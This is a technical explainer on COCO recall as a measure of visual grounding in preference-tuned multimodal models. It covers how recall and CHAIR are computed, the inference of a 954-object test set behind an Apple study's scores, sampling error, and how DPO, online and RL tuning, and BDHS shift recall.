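# Recall on COCO captioning as a measure of visual grounding in preference-tuned multimodal models

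## Image descriptions, grounding and preference tuning

COCO recall is the share of labelled objects in a set of photographs that a model names when prompted for a detailed description. The photographs come from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a public collection of everyday scenes in which people have labelled the objects. The models are multimodal language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Their best-known fault is object hallucination, or naming an object that is not in the image. Low recall indicates the opposite fault, leaving out objects that are there. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024), an Apple study of training on preferred and rejected answers, reported recall alongside several hallucination tests because a model can hallucinate less by describing less of the image.

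A high score shows that a model's words match the labels. It is weaker evidence that the words came from the picture, which is usually what people want to know when they ask whether a model is "visually grounded".

### How a model describes an image

Any multimodal model of the usual kind has at least three parts, according to Caffagni, Cocchi and colleagues (2024), in *The Revolution of Multimodal Large Language Models*: a visual encoder that turns the picture into vectors of numbers, a language model, and an adapter that connects the two. LLaVA, an open model from 2023, is a simple example. Its encoder cuts the image into square patches and computes a vector for each. A matrix then converts those vectors to the size that the language model uses for words. In the notation of *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA,

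$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

where $Z_v$ holds the encoder's output for the image, $W$ is the matrix, whose entries training sets, and $H_v$ is the resulting sequence of visual tokens. For the language model these are simply more items in the input, alongside the tokens that stand for words or pieces of words.

LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network and took larger images of 336 by 336 pixels, which gives a grid of 24 by 24 patches, or 576 visual tokens, according to *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). In LLaVA-NeXT (also called LLaVA 1.6), the family that the Apple group tuned, one image can fill up to five such grids, or 2,880 tokens, in the set-up of *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026). Other designs compress more. The Qwen3-VL models merge each two-by-two block of patches into one token, according to their developer, Qwen (2025). Google DeepMind's *Gemma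 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a maximum of between 70 and 1,120 tokens per image, depending on the setting. It also describes one model with no separate encoder, which feeds patches of 48 by 48 pixels almost directly into the language model. Small details can be lost at this stage. In Qwen3.8, one token covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, and *ResVision* (2026) reports that fine detail fades inside a single token and that counting gets worse once objects outnumber tokens.

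The language model then writes the description one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole description $y$ of $T$ tokens is the product of the steps:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x_{\text{img}}, x_{\text{text}}, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the input, consisting of the image $x_{\text{img}}$ and the prompt $x_{\text{text}}$, and $y_{<t}$ is the words already written. At each step the model can use both the image and the earlier words, and the formula does not determine how much weight it gives each.

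A captioning model can name an object because the word is likely to follow the preceding words, even when the object is not in the image. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) give the example of a photograph that a captioning system described as a plate of food with broccoli and a fork, although there was no fork. To trace the error, they trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. For this photograph, the image-only model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the words-only model's top prediction for the end of the sentence was "fork". Across the systems they compared, the ones that hallucinated more also tended to make errors consistent with the words-only model's predictions.

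Those were small networks of an earlier generation. For models like LLaVA, Amirloo and colleagues partly attribute the problem to the order of training, in which the language model learns from text alone before it receives images. That explanation fits the newest models less well, because several of them, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, use images in base training, as *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) notes. The problem is still easy to find in recent models. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models multiple-choice questions about pictures of rare but real scenes, first without the picture and then with it. They measured how often a model that answered wrongly without the picture gave the same wrong answer with it. The rate was 26% for GPT-5.5, 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 72% for the smallest open model. The paper concludes that scale does not solve the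 problem, though the average rate in the Qwen2.5-VL family drops from 63% for the smallest model to 37% for the largest.

These pictures were meant to induce errors, so the rates do not carry over to ordinary photographs. There, the expected object is usually present, and a model that names it from learned associations is usually right.

### What COCO contains

Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, collected 328,000 images of common objects in their normal surroundings. A search for "dog" tends to return large, centred dogs, so they searched Flickr for pairs such as "dog + car", and for objects together with types of scene. They chose 91 categories that a four-year-old would recognise and released outlines of the individual objects for 80 of them. The eleven without outlines include windows, doors, shoes, plates and desks. They also left out "stuff" with no clear edges, such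 as sky, street and grass. A description that correctly mentions a window and the street outside it therefore gains nothing for either on a score that uses only the 80 categories.

The average COCO image contains 3.5 object categories and 7.7 individual objects. Eight paid workers checked each image for categories. A category moved to the next stage if any of them marked it, and later stages removed false marks. Lin and colleagues estimate that this procedure caught over 99% of the categories that remained after the false marks were removed. They also found that experts often disagreed about whether an object was present, so the labels are good but open to some dispute.

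Each image also has five captions, each written by a different person. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) print the instructions in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, which told writers to describe all the important parts of the scene, leave out unimportant details and use at least eight words. The captions are therefore incomplete by design. People mention some things nearly every time and others rarely. If an image contains an elephant, they write "elephant", but they use a word like "bright" inconsistently. Chen and colleagues model this with a single number $p$, the probability that a person uses a word given that the thing it names is in the image. In their model, the recall of human captions for a word equals $p$.

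The people who wrote the captions could see the pictures, but their recall still varied from word to word because it reflected what they thought worth mentioning. A model's recall score likewise depends on both what it can recognise and what it tends to mention.

### Recall and precision

Recall and precision can be used to measure any task of collecting the right items. Suppose a shopper has a list of ten items and buys eight, six of which were on the list. Recall is the share of the listed items that the shopper bought, 6 out of 10, or 60%. Precision is the share of the purchased items that were on the list, 6 out of 8, or 75%.

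Precision and recall are each easy to raise alone. A shopper who buys only bread, one of the ten items on the list, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. A shopper who buys everything in the shop has perfect recall but very low precision. For image descriptions, the list is the set of labelled objects, and the purchases are the objects that the description names. Omitted objects lower recall, and hallucinated objects lower precision. CHAIR, the standard pair of hallucination rates for captions, measures the hallucinated objects.

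Neither measure shows whether a model used the image to identify the objects it mentions. A model that ignores the image can still name some of them correctly if it has learned which objects are common in such datasets.

### Three senses of grounding

Researchers use "grounding" for at least three different properties, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

- **Truth.** The words are true of the image. Amirloo and colleagues use the word this way when they describe hallucinations as responses that are not "factually grounded in the visual input".
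- **Dependence.** The words are there because of the image, and a different image would have led to different words. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, hold that a system whose output does not meaningfully shift when the image is removed is by definition not grounding its reasoning in it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) puts the comparison in symbols: for a model $M$, an image $x$ and a question $q$, set the answer $M(x, q)$ beside the answer $M(\emptyset, q)$ that the model gives with no image.
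- **Localisation.** The model can tie a word to a region, for instance by giving the corners of a box around the object. Qwen uses "visual grounding" in this sense, and so do Caffagni and colleagues, who treat it as a task of its own.

A model's answer can score well on recall without being grounded in the image. Suppose a photograph shows a dining room with a table and six chairs, and the prompt mentions the dining room. The file fails to load, but the model still answers that there is a table with chairs around it. A recall score would credit both objects because they are in the photograph, even though the answer didn't depend on it.

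A milder failure of grounding is probably more common and harder to catch. The model recognizes the table and plates in an image and adds "chairs" because chairs usually go with tables. Removing the whole image may well make the word disappear, so the word seems to depend on the image. Painting out only the chairs leaves the word in place, because the model inferred it from the table. Lin and colleagues name chairs among the objects whose detection relies heavily on context, and context is real evidence. A person who glimpsed a laid table through a doorway would also expect chairs. But a model that works this way will go wrong when a room has a table and no chairs.

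A description can also depend on the image and still be false. A model that mistakes a distant sheep for a dog has used the image, since it would have written something else if the field had been empty, but "dog" is still wrong. Localisation is only partial evidence of grounding, because a model could place a box for a chair beside a table simply because chairs normally stand there. A model that was never trained to draw boxes may still describe a scene accurately, with every word depending on what is in the picture.

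COCO recall counts a caption's correct mentions of labelled objects and ignores false ones, so it is only a partial measure of whether the caption is true. It doesn't directly measure whether the caption depends on the image, which has to be inferred.

### Preference tuning

A multimodal model that already follows instructions often goes through a further stage called preference tuning. The model before this stage is the base model. Each training example consists of an image, a prompt and two answers, one chosen and one rejected, and training shifts the model towards the chosen answer. Some pairs come from ranking, where people or a stronger model pick the better of two answers. Others are made by correcting the mistakes in an answer or adding mistakes to it. For a photograph of a man cutting bread, the chosen answer might be "A man slices bread at a kitchen counter", and the rejected one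 might be the same sentence with a cup of coffee added that isn't in the photograph.

The commonest method for multimodal models is direct preference optimization, or DPO, from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Earlier methods first trained a separate reward model to score answers, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the score while a penalty kept the tuned model close to its starting point. DPO gets rid of the reward model with some algebra. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to input $x$, the best possible model under that penalty has a known form:

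$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Rafailov and colleagues then assume, following the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, that the probability of someone preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both answers have the same input, so the awkward term $Z(x)$ cancels. What is left is a loss, a quantity for training to make as small as possible. It compares the log ratios of the two answers, where the log ratio $h(y)$ of an answer $y$ is

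$$h(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

and the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\big[h(y^+) - h(y^-)\big]\big)\Big]$$

The symbols are:

- $x$: the input, here an image together with a prompt
- $y^+$ and $y^-$: the chosen and the rejected answer
- $D$: the set of preference pairs, with $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it
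- $\pi_\theta$: the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$: the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the base model
- $\beta$: a positive number that sets how strongly the method discourages drift from the reference
- $\sigma$: the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1
- $\log$: the natural logarithm

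At the start, the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0)$, about 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the number inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times (\log 2 + \log 2)$, about 0.139, and the loss falls to about 0.626. Each update pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected one down, most strongly for pairs that the model currently has in the wrong order.

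The image appears in this formula only as part of $x$, and no term measures whether the model used it. If the rejected answers in a dataset mention cups that are not in the image, the model can lower its loss either by checking the image for cups or by mentioning cups less often. If the chosen answers are mostly shorter, it can lower its loss by writing less. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two log ratios, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the log-probability of the rejected answer falls by more.

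A change in recall after preference tuning leaves open what has changed in the model's use of the image. Suppose a base model names 60 of every 100 labelled objects and its tuned version names 66. The tuned model may recognise objects that the base model missed, or it may mention objects that the base model recognised but left out. It may also write longer descriptions that include more of everything, or guess more freely at what a kitchen usually contains. A drop from 60 to 54 is just as ambiguous, because a model can lose the same six objects by no longer guessing or by no longer attending to the background.

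## How the recall score is calculated

COCO recall is the share of labelled objects that a model names in its captions. Calculating it requires rules for which words in a caption count as objects and which objects count as labelled. Both sets of rules originated with CHAIR, a pair of hallucination rates that Rohrbach and colleagues published in 2018. Object HalBench, a later version of CHAIR for long descriptions, uses a different method to extract objects from the text. Recall and the hallucination rates compare the same named and labelled objects but use different denominators.

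### From prompt to list of objects

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) introduced Object HalBench to test a model they had tuned on human corrections. They drew 300 photographs at random from COCO's validation set. To make the results more stable, they used eight prompts, four from an earlier study and four written by GPT-4. All eight ask for a full description, for example "Provide a thorough description of the given image", and four explicitly request colours, shapes and textures.

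The model under test answers with a caption, usually a paragraph long. The program that Rohrbach and colleagues released then finds the objects in the caption by matching words. It puts the caption into lower case, splits it into words and turns plurals into singulars. Then it looks up each word in a list of synonyms with one line for each of the 80 COCO categories. The line for "person" includes "girl", "chef", "skier" and "villager", and the line for "dog" includes "puppy", "poodle" and "husky". The program ignores any word that isn't in the list.

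A few extra rules deal with pairs of words. "Hot dog" is its own category and doesn't count as a dog. "Baby bird" counts only as a bird, although "baby" alone counts as a person, and "train track" doesn't count as a train. If a caption contains the word "toilet", the program ignores the word "seat", which would otherwise count as a chair.

The synonym list is too loose. It puts "goat" under sheep, "panda" under bear, "bagel" under donut and "street light" under traffic light, so a model that calls a sheep a goat still gets credit for the sheep. The program also ignores how a word is used. "Orange" is one of the 80 categories, so "a woman in an orange coat" counts as naming a woman and a piece of fruit. "There are no people" counts as naming a person. If the photograph contains no orange, the mention of the orange coat counts as a hallucination but doesn't affect recall. If there is an orange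 in the photograph, the caption gets recall credit for it even if it mentions only the coat.

Such accidents are more likely in long captions, especially when the prompt asks for colours. Yu and colleagues replaced the word matching with ChatGPT, which they found missed fewer objects and picked up fewer wrong ones. They give ChatGPT the prompt and the caption, and instruct it to assume that the caption is correct, list the visible objects the caption explicitly mentions, and leave out attributes such as colour and material. Leaving out attributes should prevent the mistake with the orange coat. This step doesn't check whether the objects are actually in the image.

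ChatGPT returns object names, which have to be matched to COCO's labels before scoring, so that "puppy" counts as "dog". Yu and colleagues don't describe that step. The 2018 synonym list is the obvious tool for it, and if they used it, the score still treats "sheep" and "goat" as the same object.

### Which objects count as present

To list the objects in each photograph, the 2018 program starts with every category for which COCO has an outline in that photograph. It then runs the five human captions through the same word matching and adds any category it finds.

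Rohrbach and colleagues combined COCO's object outlines with its captions because each source misses some objects. COCO has outlines for dining tables, but people also write "table" for coffee tables and side tables, which have no outlines. With outlines alone, a model that correctly mentioned a coffee table would be counted as hallucinating a dining table. Captions alone are also inadequate because people often leave objects out. When Rohrbach and colleagues used either source by itself, the measured hallucination rates rose, and in practice the extra hallucinations were measurement errors.

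Each object added to this combined list makes the hallucination measure more lenient, because a model can mention it without penalty, but makes recall stricter, because the list is the denominator. If one of the five people wrote "coffee table", a dining table is added to the list, and a model that doesn't mention the coffee table gets a lower recall score. Word matching can also add objects that aren't in the image. For example, a human caption about an orange coat adds an orange to the list.

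The program stores the labels for each photograph as a set, in which each category appears only once. Recall therefore doesn't measure counting. A photograph with six chairs has the single label "chair", so a caption that mentions "a chair" gets full credit.

### The formulas

Write $L_k$ for the set of categories labelled in photograph $k$ and $M_k$ for the set of categories that the caption of photograph $k$ names. COCO recall is

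$$\text{Recall}^{\text{coco}} = \frac{\sum_k |M_k \cap L_k|}{\sum_k |L_k|}$$

Here $M_k \cap L_k$ is the set of categories that are both named and labelled, and the bars stand for the number of items in a set. The two CHAIR rates are

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{mentions of objects that are absent}}{\text{all mentions of objects}}$$

$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions that name at least one absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

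The $i$ stands for "instance" and the $s$ for "sentence". "Absent" means absent from the labels, and "objects" means objects in the 80 categories.

Suppose a photograph has the labels person, dog, frisbee, car and bench, and a model writes, "A woman throws a frisbee to a puppy under a tree while a cat watches."

| Word in the caption | COCO category | Among the labels? |
|---|---|---|
| woman | person | yes |
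| frisbee | frisbee | yes |
| puppy | dog | yes |
| tree | none | ignored |
| cat | cat | no |

The caption names three of the five labelled objects and misses the car and the bench, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. It mentions four objects that belong to a COCO category, and one of them, the cat, is not in the image, so $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 1/4, or 25%. Object precision is $1 - \text{CHAIR}_i$, or 75%. The tree is not counted in any of these scores because it is not a COCO category.

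Repetition affects the two measures differently. If the model adds "The puppy leaps", the 2018 program counts a fifth mention, and $\text{CHAIR}_i$ drops to 1/5 even though the sentence identifies no new object. Recall stays at 60% because it counts each labelled category at most once.

A second photograph has a single label, elephant, and the caption "An elephant walks through dry grass." Its recall is 1/1. Recall for the two photographs together can be calculated in two ways. Pooling, as in the formula above, adds up the objects from both photographs before dividing, which gives (3 + 1) / (5 + 1), or about 67%. Averaging calculates recall for each photograph and takes the mean, which gives (60% + 100%) / 2, or 80%.

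Recall can be calculated by pooling the objects from all photographs or by averaging the photographs' separate scores. If a model's captions mention three of the five labelled objects in one photograph and the only labelled object, an elephant, in another, pooled recall is 67% and average recall is 80%. Pooling gives every object equal weight, so crowded photographs count for more than simple ones. Averaging gives every photograph equal weight, so the elephant counts for more than any one of the five objects in the other photograph. If the model had missed the elephant, the pooled score would have dropped by 17 points and the average by 50. Readers therefore need to know which method each study used before comparing their recall scores.

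The hallucination rates have a similar problem. Across the two captions, $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is 1/2. Suppose a third photograph shows a person and a car, and the model writes only "A quiet street at dusk." This caption names no COCO object but still enters the denominator, so $\text{CHAIR}_s$ falls to 1/3. Yu and colleagues count only responses that mention at least one COCO object in the denominator of their response-level rate, so theirs stays at 1/2. A model therefore can't improve its Object HalBench rate by writing captions that name no COCO objects, though it can still do so by naming only the objects least likely to be wrong. Recall falls from 4/6 to 4/8 because the new caption omits both the person and the car.

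### Where the score comes from

The 2018 program pools both hallucination rates over all captions. Neither the program nor the accompanying paper includes a recall score. Rohrbach and colleagues acknowledge that missing an important object is also a failure, but they set it aside because captions are summaries and nobody expects them to cover everything in a scene. They also cite evidence that human judges care more about correctness than detail, and a study of visually impaired people in which some preferred correct captions and others preferred fuller ones.

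The argument suited the systems of the time, which wrote one sentence per image. Between 7.4% and 17.7% of those sentences contained a hallucinated object on the standard test set. The argument suits Object HalBench less well, because its prompts ask for thorough descriptions, and a model that leaves out half the scene has not followed them. Hallucination is also far more common in such descriptions. Yu and colleagues found it in 63% of the first LLaVA model's responses that mentioned any COCO object. They still reported only hallucination rates and did not define recall either.

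Hallucination rates can miss differences in how many objects models mention. Yu and colleagues reported similar response-level rates for the tuned RLHF-V model (12.2%) and GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 image-reading model (13.6%), but GPT-4V mentioned 2.1 times as many objects per response.

Recall entered the public code at some later point. The plainest definition comes from a GitHub user, Maxlinn, who rewrote the 2018 program for a newer version of Python as *CHAIR-metric-standalone*. The notes to the rewrite list recall as an addition and describe it as the percentage of labelled objects recalled "over all gt objects", where "gt" (ground truth) means the labels. That wording fits pooling. Maxlinn meant to leave the two CHAIR rates unchanged but had not run the original program to compare the results. Recall has not become part of CHAIR's standard description, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools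 & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gives only the two hallucination formulas.

In the Apple study, Amirloo and colleagues credit two different sources for their score. In the main text, they call it the recall metric from Object HalBench and cite the RLHF-V paper, but in the appendix they cite the 2018 paper. Neither cited paper defines the metric. Amirloo and colleagues describe it in one sentence, without a formula, as how many of the objects known from COCO's annotations a comprehensive caption mentions. Because the two cited papers extract objects in different ways, it is unclear whether word matching or ChatGPT produced Apple's figures. The group ran its tests on an internal version of lm-eval-harness, a common evaluation program.

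Their reason for including recall is clearer: a model can hallucinate less by describing less. In the appendix, they also criticize the common practice of reporting CHAIR without recall, which shows only one side of the trade-off.

Amirloo and colleagues reported recall but left the CHAIR hallucination rates out of their tables because they found them too noisy and not always in line with the quality of the models. They also reported other hallucination benchmarks, but those use different questions and, in some cases, different photographs. The tables therefore show how many labelled objects a model named in its captions, but not how many absent objects it named in the same captions. Some of the noise in the CHAIR rates must also affect recall. If the extraction step overlooks a bench that the caption mentions, the error distorts recall as well as the hallucination rates.

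### Counting the objects behind Apple's scores

Amirloo and colleagues do not say whether they pooled or averaged, or how many labelled objects they used. Both can be inferred with some confidence from which percentages occur in their tables.

Pooled recall is always a whole number of objects divided by the same total. If the total were 10, the only possible scores would be 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. The tables contain 27 different recall values, and 26 of them equal a whole number divided by 954, rounded to two decimals. For example, the base model's 68.13% is 650/954, 66.67% is 636/954, and 75.58% is 721/954.

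It is very unlikely to be a coincidence that 26 of the 27 percentages match fractions of 954, even allowing for a search through many possible totals. These fractions lie about 0.105 percentage points apart, so a percentage with two decimals has roughly a one-in-ten chance of matching one by luck. Averages over photographs would not produce the pattern either, because they combine fifths, thirds and halves and would usually fall between the fractions of 954.

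The exception is 74.09%, which falls between the two nearest possible scores, 74.00% for 706 objects and 74.11% for 707. Either a misprint or a run on a slightly different set of labels would explain it.

The total also fits the design of Object HalBench. If the Apple group used 300 photographs, as Yu and colleagues did, 954 labels come to about 3.2 per photograph. That is close to COCO's average of 3.5 categories per image and less than half its average number of individual objects, so the score evidently counts categories, as the 2018 program does. The total also suggests that each photograph was captioned only once, since using all eight prompts would presumably have made it eight times as large. It is harder to tell whether the labels included those from human captions, because a random sample of 300 photographs could average 3.2 labels either way.

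Each object counts for about 0.1 points, so the second decimal in the tables adds no information. A rise of one point means the model named nine or ten more objects across the whole test.

### Sampling error

A different set of photographs would have given a somewhat different score. The simplest estimate of how different treats the 954 labels as independent trials, each of which the model either names or misses. For a score $p$ based on $n$ labels, the 95% interval extends on either side by

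$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.681 \times 0.319}{954}} \approx 0.030$$

or about 3 points. The base model's 68.1% is therefore compatible with anything from roughly 65% to 71% on photographs of the same kind.

The true interval is probably slightly wider, because labels in the same photograph are not independent. A short caption misses several objects at once, and a blurred or cluttered photograph makes all its objects harder to recognize. Statisticians usually correct for this by multiplying the interval by $\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$, where $m$ is the number of labels per photograph and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. If $m = 3.2$ and we guess a correlation of 0.2 for illustration, 3 points become about 3.6.

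A tuned model that names 669 of the 954 objects gains 2 points of recall over a base model that names 650. If each model had described its own random set of photographs, the errors in both scores would add to the uncertainty of the gain. The interval around the gain would then be about ±4.1 points, too wide to show whether tuning had helped.

But both models describe the same photographs. A large dog in the foreground is easy for both, and a spoon half hidden behind a bowl is hard for both. These objects affect the two scores equally and cancel in the difference. All that matters is the objects on which the models disagree. Let $b$ be the number that only the tuned model names and $c$ the number that only the base model names. The gain is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error, which gives the 95% interval when multiplied by 1.96, is

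$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The same gain of 19 objects can come about in very different ways:

| Only the tuned model names | Only the base model names | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10 | 2.0 points | ±1.3 |
| 119 | 100 | 2.0 points | ±3.0 |

In the first case, the tuned model still names most of the objects the base model named and adds others, and the gain is clearly larger than zero. In the second, it misses a hundred objects that the base model named but names a slightly larger number of new ones, so the gain could easily be chance. Tuned models start as copies of the base model, so one would expect results closer to the first case, at least after light training, but how close has to be measured.

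Published percentages give the difference between $b$ and $c$ but not their sum. For example, the untuned versions of LLaVA 1.6 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters both score 68.13%, which is 650 objects each, but Apple's tables do not show whether they are the same 650. Checking this requires the captions, or at least a record of which labelled objects each model named in each photograph. That record also makes it easy to allow for the clustering of labels. One can draw 300 photographs at random from the 300, with repeats allowed, recompute the gap between the models, repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Because photographs are drawn whole, objects that the models tend to miss together stay together.

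## A controlled comparison of preference-tuning methods

Papers on preference tuning often introduce a dataset, a training method and a base model together, so it is hard to tell which of them improved the results. Amirloo and colleagues varied the dataset and training method but kept the same base model, LLaVA 1.6-7B, a 2024 model with about 7 billion parameters that is far weaker than today's best. They reported COCO recall for almost every run. Depending on the tuning, the model named between 64% and 77% of the labelled objects.

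### One base model, several ways to tune it

The study compares offline, online and reinforcement-learning methods. Offline methods train on a fixed set of preference pairs collected beforehand. DPO is the main offline method in the study, which also includes two related methods, IPO and SLiC.

In an online method, the model writes two answers to a prompt during training, a judge picks the better one, and the model trains on that pair. The judge was LLaVA 1.6-34B, a larger model of the same family, instructed to prefer the answer with less hallucination. The comparison also included a mixed version, which randomly uses either the fixed pair or a newly generated one for each example.

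The two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), need a separate reward model. PPO was long the standard choice. RLOO generates four answers to each prompt and reinforces each one according to how far its reward exceeds the average reward of the other three.

The preference pairs came from three public datasets: POVID with 17,000 examples, VLFeedback with 80,000 and RLHF-V with 5,700. To control for dataset size, the group also drew 5,000 pairs at random from each and repeated the DPO runs.

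### How each dataset makes its pairs

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, built POVID by adding mistakes to good answers. They drew 17,000 examples at random from LLaVA-Instruct, a dataset the LLaVA developers had already used to train their models, and kept the original answers as the chosen ones. GPT-4V then created the rejected answers by rewriting the originals with plausible errors. For image descriptions, the errors were objects that often appear in such scenes but were absent from the image, wrong relationships between objects, and wrong attributes such as colour. For a photograph of two men in a small boat with a television on board, the rejected description adds fishing poles for the men but keeps most of the other wording.

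Li, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Silkie*, built the VLFeedback dataset from about 80,000 prompts drawn from nine sources. A quarter of the prompts came from LLaVA's data, and others concerned medical images or images containing a lot of text. For each prompt, four models chosen at random from a pool of twelve wrote answers. GPT-4V rated each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, and the answers were ranked by average rating. Each prompt gives six pairs of answers, minus any ties. On a sample of 100 comparisons, human judges agreed with GPT-4V 83.1% of the time. The chosen and rejected answers usually come from different models, so they can differ in style and length as well as in accuracy.

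To build the RLHF-V dataset, Yu and colleagues asked human editors to rewrite the wrong segments of a model's answers. The corrected version is the chosen answer and the original is the rejected one. In the first release, which has 1,400 prompts, the editors changed an average of 2.65 segments per answer, and 41.2% of the corrections concerned objects. The corrected answers averaged 64.4 words. Amirloo's group used a later release that draws on more varied sources.

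### Recall after tuning

The table gives recall for the untuned models and for the main tuned versions of LLaVA 1.6-7B. The last column converts each difference in recall from the base model into a number of objects, using the total of 954 labelled objects implied by the published percentages. BDHS is the group's own method for making rejected answers.

| Model or method | Data | Recall | Objects gained or lost |
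|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6-7B, untuned | none | 68.13 | 0 |
| LLaVA 1.6-13B, untuned | none | 68.13 | 0 |
| LLaVA 1.6-34B, untuned | none | 71.17 | +29 |
| DPO | POVID, 17,000 pairs | 73.48 | +51 |
| DPO | POVID, 5,000 pairs | 71.80 | +35 |
| DPO | VLFeedback, full | 66.67 | −14 |
| DPO | VLFeedback, 5,000 pairs | 68.03 | −1 |
| DPO | RLHF-V, 5,700 pairs | 64.26 | −37 |
| DPO | RLHF-V, 5,000 pairs | 64.68 | −33 |
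| DPO | BDHS, 5,000 pairs | 75.58 | +71 |
| IPO | POVID | 69.81 | +16 |
| SLiC | POVID | 74.32 | +59 |
| Online DPO | POVID prompts | 68.45 | +3 |
| Online DPO | RLHF-V prompts | 68.13 | 0 |
| Mixed DPO | POVID | 74.53 | +61 |
| Mixed DPO | RLHF-V | 67.82 | −3 |
| PPO | POVID prompts | 67.19 | −9 |
| RLOO | POVID prompts | 64.57 | −34 |

The effect of preference tuning on recall depends on the dataset. With DPO on 5,000 pairs, tuning on POVID raises recall and tuning on RLHF-V lowers it, although both datasets aim to reduce hallucination. The POVID model names 68 more objects than the RLHF-V model, a recall gap of 7 points.

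The changes in recall under offline DPO seem to come from the datasets' written answers, and hardly at all from their images or prompts. For each dataset, the offline and online runs use the same images and prompts, but online DPO trains on answers that the model has just written itself. On POVID, offline DPO raises recall to 73.48, while online DPO leaves it at 68.45, close to the base score of 68.13. On RLHF-V, offline DPO lowers recall to 64.26, while online DPO gives exactly the base score.

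Amirloo and colleagues interpret the online result on POVID differently. They point out that POVID's pairs target hallucination, whereas two answers from the same model may not differ much in hallucination, which would weaken the training signal. That could explain why recall barely changes online, but it doesn't explain why a strong signal against hallucination raises recall with POVID and lowers it with RLHF-V.

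The choice of loss matters too. Write $\Delta = h(y^+) - h(y^-)$ for the gap between the log ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. In a common notation, the losses for one pair are

$$\text{DPO: } -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) \qquad \text{IPO: } (\beta\Delta - 1)^2 \qquad \text{SLiC: } \max(0,\, 1-\beta\Delta)$$

The DPO loss always falls as the gap widens, but at a decreasing rate. The IPO loss is lowest when the gap is exactly $1/\beta$ and rises if the gap grows further. The SLiC loss stops falling once the gap reaches $1/\beta$. The group tried values of $\beta$ from 0.8 to 1.0 for IPO and from 0.02 to 0.2 for SLiC, so in this notation the target gap was about 1 for IPO and at least 5 for SLiC. The IPO loss therefore gave less incentive to move away from the base model, which may be why the IPO model gained 16 objects while the SLiC model gained 59.

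PPO and RLOO used POVID's images and prompts but did not train on its answers. Their reward model was built from VLFeedback because training against one built from POVID made the model's answers collapse. Neither method raised recall, which again suggests that POVID's images and prompts do little to improve it without POVID's answers.

Model size makes less difference than one might expect. The untuned 7B and 13B models name the same number of objects, and the untuned 34B model names only 29 more. After DPO on 5,000 BDHS pairs, the 7B model names 42 more objects than the untuned 34B model.

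### How BDHS makes rejected answers

Bias-driven hallucination sampling (BDHS) starts from an image, a prompt and a correct answer. The model being trained generates the rejected answer itself, so the method needs neither human editors nor a stronger model such as GPT-4V. If the model gets little information from the image, it has to rely on learned biases about what such an image contains.

1. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each visual token and hides the token if the number is below 0.99. About one token in a hundred stays visible, or some 29 out of 2,880.
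2. It splits the correct answer into sentences and cuts each sentence at a random point.
3. The model completes each sentence from the cut onwards. If a sentence opens with "yes" or "no", the program first swaps that word for its opposite half of the time.
4. The program joins the new sentences and measures how close they are in meaning to the correct answer. If the similarity is above a threshold of 0.97, it tries again with a new mask and new cuts.
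5. On the fifth attempt, the model writes a whole answer without any of the correct text, and the program accepts it whatever the similarity.

The result becomes the rejected answer for DPO, and the correct answer is the chosen one. In symbols, the model draws the new ending of sentence $k$ from

$$\tilde{y}^-_{k,2} \sim \pi_\theta\big(\cdot \mid \tilde{x},\; y^+_{<k},\; y^+_{k,1}\big)$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the prompt with the mostly hidden image, $y^+_{<k}$ is the correct text of the earlier sentences and $y^+_{k,1}$ is the part of sentence $k$ before the cut. An error in one sentence can't spread to the next, because the model always continues from correct text.

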